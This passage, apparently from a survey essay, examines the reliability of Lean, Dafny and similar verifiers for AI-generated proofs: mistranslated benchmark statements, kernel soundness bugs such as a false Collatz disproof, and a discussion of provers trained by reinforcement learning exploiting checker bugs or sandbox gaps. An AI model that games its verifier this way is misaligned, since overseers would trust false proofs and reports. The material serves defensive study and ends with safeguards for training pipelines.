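| Intended value of b² − 4b + 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Value in Lean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

In Lean, N no longer contains 1 or 2, while M still contains 2. M now contains every element of N as well as 2, so the formal statement is false and no prover can prove it.

A problem in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, had the opposite fault. It concerns an infinite word in the letters a and b with minimal period N. The formal version expressed "minimal" by requiring that no number smaller than N be a period. That included zero, which Lean counts as a period of every word because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. No word can satisfy the hypothesis, so a model could use the contradiction to prove the theorem in a few lines without doing any combinatorics. The corrected statement has to exclude zero.

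Some defects involve no suspicious operation. In a 1981 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, contestants had to find f(4, 1981) for a function f that grows extremely fast. The miniF2F version requires only a proof of a rule that relates each value f(4, y + 1) to the one before it. That statement is true and well formed, but it leaves out the last part of the problem.

### Why the findings are not an error rate

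A single statement can trigger several checks, and some statements are counted twice. Two of the miniF2F versions contain the same formal statements, sorted differently into training and test sets, and each contributes the same 74 findings. The 4,833 findings across 10,318 problems therefore don't show that nearly half the problems are faulty.

A finding may be a false alarm. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 findings by hand and found that in 13 of them the statement ruled out the dangerous input in a way the software had missed. Even an unguarded operation can be harmless. For instance, the rule a/b + c/b = (a + c)/b remains true in Lean when b is zero, because both sides equal 0.

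The 398 certified findings are firmer, but not all of them show that a statement is wrong. Exactly half are axioms in one collection, ProverBench, and an axiom can spoil an exercise even if the claim it states is correct. The example Ammanamanchi and colleagues give is an axiom that −1 < −a/(1 + a) whenever a > −1, which is true. The 79 counterexamples are better evidence of wrong statements.

The software also misses defects like the one in the 1981 problem. To test whether language models could find such defects, the auditors gave them 92 problems with known errors and asked about six kinds of error in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87 per cent of the errors, but only 30 per cent of its reports were right. GPT-5.2 found 91 per cent, with 24 per cent of its reports right. These models can reduce how much a person has to read, but someone still has to sort the real errors from a larger number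 of false alarms.

Correcting formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 problems that had certified faults and were impossible to prove as written. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but after the repairs one solved three and the other solved two. Scores fell when the auditors tested provers on a version of ProofNet in which people had strengthened statements that were too weak. The two effects can partly cancel, so a benchmark's scores may look reasonable even when many of its problems are wrong.

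### Four questions about a Lean proof

Research mathematics is harder to audit than benchmark problems, which are short and mostly have a written version to compare them with. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-generated mathematics, many of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, responded in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) with four questions to settle before trusting such a proof: whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper, whether the code compiles, which axioms the proof uses, and whether a second kernel accepts it.

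Buzzard illustrates the first question with a definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem is false in Lean if it is stated as aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and every exponent n of at least 3, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The false statement still compiles, since Lean doesn't require a statement to be true in order to define it. The error would surface only when an attempt to prove the statement failed.

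Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, a weaker result. OpenAI had said only that the code accompanied the papers, so a reader would be wrong to assume that the code always proves the main result.

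For some theorems, even reading the statement is a large job. The company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. To understand its statement, a reader has to check about 5,600 lines of definitions spread through more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

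Buzzard says the best evidence that the formal statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is a good argument that no group is missing from the list, because if a wrong definition left out a real simple group, the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But if the theorem says only that every finite simple group is on the list, it could still be proved with a definition that wrongly added an extra group.

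The second question takes a lot of computing power to answer when a proof is large. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the proof compiled.

Answering the third question exposes proofs with gaps. Lean can list the axioms any theorem depends on. A finished proof normally needs at most three standard ones, including the axiom of choice. According to Lean's documentation, `sorryAx` in the list indicates a use of `sorry`, and three other axioms indicate proofs that rely on the compiler, such as those using `native_decide`.

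The fourth question matters because the kernel itself can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The question has become easy to answer because a single command now rechecks a project with four additional kernels, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026).

No number of agreeing kernels can settle the first question. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* shows this on a small scale. The website used the four questions to audit 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

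### What the Fermat proof formalized

Anthropic's formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matches the theorem. It requires a, b and c to be positive, which rules out trivial solutions that include zero, and it is only a few lines long, so anyone who knows the theorem can check it. But a mathematician might also want to know whether the 13 million lines of formal proof follow the published proof, and whether the intermediate results match those in the literature.

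*What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compared selected parts of the code with the papers it was based on. One AI agent compared each part with its source, and a second checked the first agent's report against both texts. The second check was sensible because language models often raise false alarms in this kind of work.

The code follows the usual strategy. A counterexample to the theorem would produce an unusual elliptic curve, called a Frey curve. (An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation.) The proof shows that this curve would have to be modular, meaning that it corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular form. This would lead to a modular form of a kind that doesn't exist, so there is no counterexample.

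The code and the papers define "modular" differently, though. In the paper that Asher used for comparison, a curve is modular if there is a suitable map onto it from one of a standard family of curves. The Lean definition requires a modular form whose coefficients match numbers obtained by counting the curve's solutions modulo various primes. Deriving the paper's version from the Lean version takes a further theorem, which the audit did not find in the code. Other results cover only Frey curves, whereas those in the literature are more general.

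None of the differences was a mathematical error. They can't affect Fermat's Last Theorem, because its formal statement uses only natural numbers, addition and powers, and the kernel has checked every step of the proof, whatever the definitions along the way are called. The differences matter to someone who wants to reuse an intermediate result and assumes from its name that it matches the version in the literature. Similar differences could change the meaning of the classification of finite simple groups, because its formal statement includes thousands of lines of definitions.

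### A true theorem and an unchecked paper

A formal proof can establish a theorem without showing that the written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) begin with a simple theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a "proof" that used the wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version of the argument. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might think the original argument was sound.

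This is to be expected when the only goal is a proof that compiles. The model has the correct formal statement and uses the written proof as a guide. If it reaches a mistake or a step that is hard to formalize, it can look for a different argument, and Lean accepts any valid proof.

The paper's main example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the problem (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). OpenAI published a written proof that a smooth flow can break down, together with what it called "Lean 4 formalizations of the results presented in" that proof.

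Bastounis and colleagues found that two of the intermediate results differ between the written and Lean versions. One is Lemma 8.6, which concerns an operation N that differentiates a periodic function of two variables in a fixed direction. The lemma limits the size of N⁻¹F, the result of undoing N on a function F. The written version bounds the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F by the size of F and its first m + 4 derivatives, while the Lean version uses the first m + 5. The written bound implies the Lean one but not the other way round, so Lean has checked a weaker result.

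The extra derivative comes from a slightly wasteful estimate. Both proofs show that an infinite sum over the points k of a two-dimensional grid is finite. In the paper, the terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, which is fast enough because the number of grid points at distance r from the center grows only in proportion to r. The Lean proof makes the terms shrink with the fourth power instead, which requires one more derivative. The functions involved have derivatives of every order, so the proof of the main theorem still works.

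The other difference is larger. The paper bounds a term involving the fluid's pressure by a quantity that depends on the size of the velocity. The bound in Lean also depends on how quickly the velocity changes in space, and neither bound obviously implies the other. The paper cites a standard theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, whereas the Lean proof takes an indirect route that needs only an easier special case. That may well have been simpler than formalizing the cited theorem.

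Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the paper still needs ordinary peer review. That seems right, although their examples give little reason to doubt the paper, since an estimate that is off by one derivative is much less serious than a false lemma. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) likewise treats the first example as a weaker theorem, not as an error in the mathematics.

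GPT-6 Astra found each of the two mismatches in a little over three minutes, although the researchers had told it which passage to check and that they suspected a mistranslation. Confirming the results by hand took much longer.

Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's proof seems eligible for the prize only through "a controversial loophole". Lean can't settle whether OpenAI proved the theorem that people wanted, because the dispute is about which problem the prize was meant for.

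### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of autoformalization. They imagine a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation, p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0, has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This identity is true of every number, but if the equation has a solution for every natural number n, then no n fits the definition and r doesn't exist.

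No algorithm can always tell whether the number n exists. Any computer program can be turned into a polynomial in nine unknowns that has a solution exactly when the program halts. The number n therefore exists exactly when some program runs forever on at least one input. Even a device that could determine whether any given program halts on any given input could not decide this in every case. Adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition makes the problem harder, without limit. This is the basis for their claim that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem".

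Lean gives no warning in such a case. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, setting x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 solves the equation for every n, so the number in the definition does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function therefore gives n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

The theorem is correct but much narrower than the slogan, because it applies to a translator that must always give an answer and never be wrong. Turing's halting result likewise rules out a perfect program verifier, and imperfect verifiers are still useful. A translator could decline to answer. It could also write the author's assumption into the formal text, as a claim that such an n exists, and leave the proof to someone else. Bastounis and colleagues require the translator to refuse whenever the assumption is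 false, so it must check the author's mathematics as well as translate it, which no human translator could always do either.

In spring 2026, Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems did most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Lean users then read some of the output. One looked at a book for which Meta reported that 56 per cent of the target statements were formalized, and could not find one without a fatal error. Another found that the successful part of an algebraic geometry text consisted of results already in Lean's library. These are comments in an online discussion about a few of the books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole project. They do show that tens of thousands of accepted declarations can include long stretches that don't match the books.

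### Comparing a specification with a program

Software has one advantage over mathematics here, because a program can be compared with its specification in both directions. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) bases a score on this. Dafny must prove that the program meets the specification, as in ordinary verification, and also that the specification allows only what the program does.

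An example is a method `Max` that returns the larger of two integers a and b, with the single postcondition `max >= a`. The program is correct, and Dafny verifies it. For the second proof, a short test method takes an arbitrary number, assumes that it satisfies the postcondition, and asserts that it equals the program's result. The assertion fails because, with a = 1 and b = 5, the number 3 satisfies the postcondition but the program returns 5. This shows that the specification is too weak.

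The two proofs show only that the program and the specification agree, so both can contain the same mistake, as with SpecRL. Zeng and colleagues therefore have a language model translate the specification back into English so that the user can compare it with the original request. The translation is easier to read than the specification, but it can contain mistakes of its own, as Bastounis and colleagues point out for proofs.

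Because the score tests for a unique result, it also rejects specifications that rightly allow several answers, such as one that accepts either position of a value that occurs twice in an array.

The proofs can also be hard to find. Zeng and colleagues had Claude 4 write detailed specifications for problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, and could confirm a correct specification for only about 7 per cent of the problems. The rest were not necessarily wrong, since a proof can fail for many other reasons. On the full task of writing a program with an equivalent specification, the best model they tested, Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 75.81 per cent of an older set of simple problems and none of the new ones. That model dates from 2025, and later models are much better at the proving.

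### What each test of faithfulness can miss

The faults above require different tests. For each test, the table lists one fault it would find and the main kind it would miss.

| Test | Fault it would find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trying examples with known answers | The `Max` specification, which accepts 3 as the larger of 1 and 5 | Errors on inputs that nobody tried |
| Searching for a counterexample | The version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero | True statements that are weaker than intended |
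| Deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses | The "minimal period" that no word can have | Hypotheses that are possible but wrong |
| Proving equivalence to a program or reference | The `Max` specification again | Errors that the program or reference shares |
| Having a language model compare the texts | The missing last part of the 1981 problem | Some real errors, among many false alarms |
| Having an expert read the statement | The paper on Lech's conjecture whose code proves a corollary | Mistakes in long definitions and unfamiliar notation |

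Examples work best for programs, where anyone can run a test. It is much harder to try out a statement about all infinite words or all finite groups. For theorems, attempting a proof is often more revealing, and a surprisingly easy proof is a good reason to reread the statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Aristotle, an AI prover, settled a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was trivial because the formal version was weaker than what Erdős had meant, which nobody had noticed until then.

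Reading is the only way to compare a formal statement directly with what someone meant, and an expert's approval isn't final because experts make mistakes too. DafnySynthesis is a collection of Dafny programs with specifications written by experts. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which 10 per cent of those specifications were wrong, and their own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18 per cent. These programs were simple, so someone reading thousands of lines of unfamiliar definitions is unlikely to do better.

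The benchmark audit also contains a mistake of this kind. One of its examples of a missing hypothesis is a ProofNet exercise about a linear map T from a vector space V. The exercise is to prove that V has a subspace U that meets the null space of T only at zero and whose image under T is the whole range of T. The Lean version omits the textbook's assumption that V is finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that the theorem may fail without this condition, but it holds for every vector space. The axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, guarantees that the null space has a complement, which can serve as U. The Lean statement is therefore a true generalization of the exercise, and the omission does no harm. Trying to prove the statement in Lean would have shown this.

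## Errors in the checkers themselves

Even a faithful formal statement offers no assurance if the checker accepts an invalid proof of it. Lean's elaborator expands an author's text into a complete proof object, which the kernel then checks. The kernel catches mistakes made by the elaborator and by tactics, but not its own. In 2026, people using AI models found a series of bugs in the kernel and in the software it runs on.

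### What users trust when Lean accepts a proof

Besides the kernel, the trusted base includes the axioms a proof uses and, with tactics such as `native_decide`, the compiler. The tactic `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-width binary numbers, also relies on the compiler. If the compiled code disagrees with the definition it implements, someone can use the difference to prove a falsehood. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* calls `bv_decide` generally trustworthy but warns that external checkers cannot confirm such proofs because they have no access to the compiler.

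The kernel depends on a runtime system that manages memory and on the GMP library for arithmetic with large numbers. According to *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's notes for a September release, older versions of GMP have bugs that can make Lean's results unsound in rare cases.

A training program that reads Lean's messages to decide whether a proof passed also relies on Lean's frontend, which processes source files and reports errors. In 2025, at least three invalid proofs by the theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed because of a frontend bug.

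The security company Trail of Bits found another fault outside the kernel while using GPT-5.6 to test a method of code review. The fault was in a low-level function that extracts parts of strings, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few meaningless lines next to the blue check marks that Lean's editor uses to mark an accepted theorem.

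### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Kernel bugs are more serious because the rest of Lean's design depends on the kernel. In March 2026, searches assisted by Claude found seven kernel bugs in Rocq. On July 22, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) plays down that bug because an attacker had to run code in the same process as the kernel, and anyone who can do that has simpler ways to cheat.

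Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Kumar's proof relied on a bug in the kernel rather than a real counterexample. The kernel mishandled nested inductive types, which are data types whose definitions use the new type inside another type, such as a list. While processing some of these definitions, it dropped certain arguments without checking them. An invalid argument could then lead to a contradiction, from which any theorem follows.

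The proof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains that nanoda did check the arguments that Lean's kernel had dropped. But the week-old version that Kumar used had an unrelated bug, which made it wrongly accept an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, and Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of receiving a report on July 28. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

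A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was ported from it. The number of checkers that accept a proof is therefore a poor measure of how independent they are.

### The later search for kernel bugs

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used a cybersecurity AI to search for more mistakes in the kernel. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. A second postmortem followed on August 24. The September release notes describe three more ways to prove a contradiction, which Selsam found with OpenAI's internal models.

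One error came from the way the kernel cached its results. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition, and its test sometimes misses a true equality. For example, it might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but not that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped all expressions it had found equal, so it would accept that A equals C if it had already checked the other two pairs. Its results therefore depended on the order of the checks, and a specially constructed input could turn this inconsistency into a contradiction.

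The second bug made the kernel skip a check when it could not fully work out an expression's type. The third was in the runtime, which uses a 32-bit counter to count references to an object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could overflow the counter, corrupt the object and obtain a proof of a contradiction.

| Fault | Where it was | What happened with nanoda |
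|---|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments (the Collatz case) | Kernel | A week-old version accepted the proof because of a separate bug |
| OpenAI's first group of bugs | Kernel | It caught all of them |
| Answers that depended on earlier questions | Kernel | It caught both known exploits |
| Skipped check on an expression's type | Kernel | It accepted the false proof |
| Overflowing counter | Runtime | It was unaffected because it doesn't use Lean's runtime |

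All three later bugs require deliberately constructed input, so someone writing ordinary Lean code is very unlikely to trigger them. They matter when a proof comes from an untrusted source. *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones.

### Errors in solvers and program verifiers

Dafny and Verus have no small kernel to recheck the results of the solver Z3, so an incorrect program can pass if Z3 wrongly reports that no values violate a claim. The opposite error only causes the verifier to reject a correct program.

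Researchers found many solver bugs before language models could help find them. In *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) combined pairs of formulas with known answers into new formulas whose answers were also known. In four months of testing the solvers Z3 and CVC4, they found 45 confirmed bugs, 29 of which affected soundness. In *Testing Dafny*, Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues (2022) used random programs with known outcomes and found 31 confirmed bugs in Dafny's verifier and compilers. The testing methods and effort differed, and many of the bugs could not have let a wrong program pass, so these counts don't show that Dafny is less reliable than Lean.

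### Do models exploit these bugs without being asked?

Most of the kernel bugs described above were found by deliberate searches, so they don't show whether a model would exploit one on its own to get a proof accepted. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect that trained provers will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. De Moura, in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, likewise warns that reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut", and calls the kernel's soundness essential for AI safety.

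Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. He has seen only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. The Collatz proof was not a spontaneous attack either. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kumar used it to help launch his company, which relies on a different proof checker.

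The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs are consistent with Breitner's account, because training rewards any false proof that the checker accepts, even one that exploits a bug by accident.

How likely a model is to learn to exploit a checker bug depends on how easily it can trigger the bug by chance. Suppose a prover makes ten million attempts during training. If its ordinary proofs trigger a frontend bug once in 10,000 attempts, about 1,000 false proofs will earn a reward. If an exploit requires an intricate construction that the model would write by chance only once in a billion attempts, it has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing during training. If it does appear, GRPO can reinforce it strongly, as with any rare success, and the model can reuse a proof of a contradiction on every other problem.

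A model can also find errors deliberately rather than by luck, by reading the kernel's source code, looking for a missing check and testing its idea, as a security researcher would. Training could encourage this search. An agent that can't find a proof might examine the checker instead, and a reward for a successful exploit would make it more likely to do so again.

Provers that write ordinary tactics cannot reach the known kernel bugs, so Breitner's experience with them is what one would expect. It is weaker evidence about agents that can inspect Lean's code and run their own programs. According to the LessWrong post, it is unclear whether OpenAI found all its bugs deliberately or whether reward hacking exposed some of them.

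Max and Thomas, who wrote that post, have bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated proof will fool experts within a year. The proof must pass comparator, Lean's tool for judging untrusted proofs, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine it. The flaw must take at least 48 hours to find, and it may be a misleading statement instead of a checker bug. Max expects this to happen because reinforcement learning so often produces models that cheat. Thomas also expects models to cheat, but thinks the Lean community will catch them sooner. For example, the elaborator rejects the malformed definition in the Collatz proof when it is written as ordinary source code.

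### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

Listing a proof's axioms exposes `sorry` and any axiom that the author added. But a Lean file can contain metaprograms, which change how Lean processes the file. A malicious metaprogram could add a theorem without sending it to the kernel, or redefine notation so that a theorem appears to mean something else.

Comparator addresses both problems. A trusted person writes a challenge file containing the theorem without its proof. The model submits a solution file, which comparator builds in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the model's code from affecting the rest of the computer. Comparator then exports the proof as plain data and checks it outside the sandbox. A solution passes only if its theorem and every definition the theorem depends on match the challenge exactly, the proof uses only permitted axioms, and the chosen kernels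 accept the proof.

The export stops attacks that depend on running code beside the kernel, such as one using Hulin's bug, but not attacks that survive in the exported data. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the Collatz bug could get a false proof past comparator, so the manual now recommends using several kernels whenever a submission might be malicious.

Comparator also has a trusted base. Its entry in Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware, and describes a workaround for a known vulnerability in the sandbox. Comparator also assumes that nobody has already compiled the solution in the same environment, because compiling it could have altered the challenge file. Boris Alexeev pointed out that he often works on a solution for a long time and has probably compiled it before using comparator (Alexeev and Rute,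 2025). In the same discussion, Jason Rute thought that several of the tool's assumptions were probably unrealistic in practice. A training system can meet the assumption about earlier compilation more easily than a person can, by starting every check in a fresh environment.

### Is a second checker worth having?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checking is worth its drawbacks. Lean keeps a complete proof object so that another program can check it. Isabelle doesn't need one, because its programming language allows only the kernel's rules to create a theorem. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) objects to the memory that proof objects use and to the complicated features that systems with proof objects tend to have in their kernels. Nested inductive types caused trouble in Lean, as did pattern matching with recursive functions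 in Rocq. Isabelle derives such features outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so mistakes in them cannot lead to a contradiction.

Just after the Collatz proof appeared, Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing proof objects to towing a spare car that turns out not to work when the first one breaks down. He also acknowledged that Isabelle has had soundness bugs, and recommended HOL Light or HOL4, which have very small kernels, to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

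De Moura draws the opposite lesson from the same case, because fooling both checkers required two different bugs, one of which was already fixed, and nanoda caught everything in OpenAI's first group. He also rejects the suggestion that Lean should remove metaprogramming, because an attacker could still write the compiled files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad proofs by itself, and proof objects let that check run separately from the rest of Lean.

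The later bugs don't quite answer Paulson, because the people who tested those exploits on nanoda already knew they were exploits. They do show that a second kernel can reject false proofs that the first accepts. That matters more in training than in ordinary mathematics, because a training system checks huge numbers of proofs from a model that gains by finding errors in the checker. The protection is limited, though, because nanoda also accepted one of the three later exploits. A model rewarded for passing both kernels would be under pressure to find false proofs that both accept.

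### Kernels with a proof of their own

A kernel can avoid programming mistakes of this kind if someone proves that it never accepts a contradiction. Breitner supervised Claude as it wrote such a kernel, con-leche, in Lean, together with the proof. The theorem shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that every type and value can be interpreted as a set so that the accepted theorems are true. A contradiction has no such model, so con-leche cannot accept one. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, Lean users used con-leche to help check it.

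The proof assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, Thomas Hales (2026) cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who translated standard set theory into a type theory of the kind Lean uses, and translated a version of that type theory back into set theory with added axioms about very large sets. These translations are reassuring about the logic, but they don't show whether a particular kernel implements it correctly.

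Con-leche addresses errors in the implementation, but the official Lean kernel checked its proof, and bugs in Lean's compiler or runtime could still affect it. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. De Moura thinks the Rust compiler and runtime are very unlikely to have the same bugs as Lean's, so running both kernels gives strong protection. Lean now includes both, along with nanoda and lean4lean.

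Hales also worries more broadly about using AI to check and repair the tools that check AI. According to 虎嗅网's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese press article about his post, he asks how anyone can show that an AI that searched the kernel for bugs did not leave a hidden flaw or back door. Con-leche partly addresses this concern, even though Claude wrote it, because a hidden flaw would also have to get past the consistency proof. People still have to read the theorem's statement and confirm that it describes the program they run.

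Project size is a more immediate limit. Con-leche can check all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but one recent project has more than 50 million lines. De Moura says the current approach to external checking does not scale to such projects, because the checkers cannot yet recheck only what has changed.

An ordinary proof that several current kernels accept is very strong evidence that its formal statement is true. The evidence is weaker if the proof comes from a model that has had millions of chances to find a flaw in one particular kernel. These errors don't support either of the extreme reactions Buzzard describes in his Xena Project post, that a Lean proof is certainly correct or that it tells us very little.

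### What a training pipeline should check

The Lean manual's advice is for someone judging a single proof. A training system that rewards proofs needs the same protections, along with some way to notice when the reward itself has gone wrong:

1. Keep the formal statement and its definitions where the model cannot change them, and compare every submission with that copy.
2. Build each submission in a fresh sandbox, without access to the checker, the reward program or other attempts.
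3. Allow only Lean's three standard axioms, which also excludes proofs that rely on compiled calculations.
4. Export the proof and check it with current versions of several kernels, including at least one that doesn't use Lean's runtime.
5. Give no reward if the kernels disagree, and have someone investigate the proof.
6. Mix in some statements that are known to be false. An accepted proof of one of them reveals a fault without anyone having to understand the exploit.

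The extra kernels need to check only the proofs that the official kernel has accepted, but even this could be slow. If con-leche had to recheck all of Mathlib for each of a million proofs, at 100 seconds each time, it would take more than three years. Putting a thousand proofs in each export would cut the time spent on Mathlib to a little over a day. The system could use the official kernel's results to choose which proofs to keep, and wait for the other kernels to finish before updating the model.

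Banning metaprograms from submissions is also sensible, although it can't replace a sound kernel. Most provers don't need them, and the ban makes it harder for a model to find an exploit by accident.

Dafny and Verus produce no proof object that a second kernel could check, but a training system can at least run some of the accepted programs on test inputs and check their postconditions. If a postcondition fails on a valid input, there is an error in the verifier, the solver or the compiler, whether or not the specification matches what the user wanted.

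## How formally verified software has held up in use

Few people have searched systematically for faults in finished software that came with a proof. Those who did found most of the faults in unverified code, and most of the rest in specifications and tools. None of the faults described here came from a proof kernel accepting an invalid proof. The two classic studies predate today's language models and concern software that experts wrote and proved themselves.

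### A verified C compiler

CompCert translates C programs into assembly code. Its developers proved that the assembly code behaves as the C program does, provided that the program avoids operations that the C standard leaves undefined. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs that each had only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. A compiler whose output differed from the rest was almost certainly wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and they found that every compiler they tested, including CompCert, had produced wrong code without reporting an error.

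CompCert had six such bugs, all in its front end, an early stage that the proof did not cover. One affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true, but the compiled program returned false. Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on one instruction field. CompCert sometimes put a larger number there, and the assembler rejected the code. The optimization stages, where every other compiler had bugs, produced no wrong code in about six years of processor time.

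This is strong evidence for the proof, because Csmith concentrates on those stages. But the programs it generated contained no strings, floating-point numbers or recursion. Testing followed by repairs can also greatly reduce miscompilation without a proof. The share of random programs that LLVM miscompiled fell from about 0.2 per cent in version 1.9 to 0.0002 per cent in version 2.8.

Researchers later found bugs in CompCert's verified code too. *SoK* (2024), a review of guarantees in software security, mentions one hidden by an incomplete specification and another hidden by an invalid axiom. It also discusses seL4, an operating system kernel proved to let information flow only where the security policy allows. Five years after that proof, the Spectre attack showed that secrets could leak through the processor.

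### Three verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. Each has a proof about the protocol that keeps the copies consistent. The researchers spent more than eight months reading code, writing tests and running the servers with simulated network and disk failures. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

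Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Verdi's server crashed when a single read from the network returned only part of a client's request. It also erased its saved state before it had safely written the replacement, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Another of the eleven is harder to classify because it occurred in a function generated from verified code. The function ran out of stack memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others. It followed the protocol correctly, but the proof did not cover memory use.

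Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's servers ignored duplicate requests, but the specification did not require them to. When Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove this behavior, the program still verified. The developers replied that they had never understood the specification to include this protection.

The last three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build program stopped reading Dafny's output after a line that reported no errors, so it missed the next line, which reported that the solver had crashed. After such a crash, even a program that asserted a falsehood would pass verification. None of these five bugs made the existing servers misbehave, but they could have allowed a faulty version to pass verification.

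Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in wide use. Of the 555 bugs, 390 were in storage and management tools and 12, about 2 per cent, were in the protocols, which shows how little of a real system a protocol proof covers. The researchers warn against comparing the totals with those for the verified systems, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users.

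### Two AI-written programs

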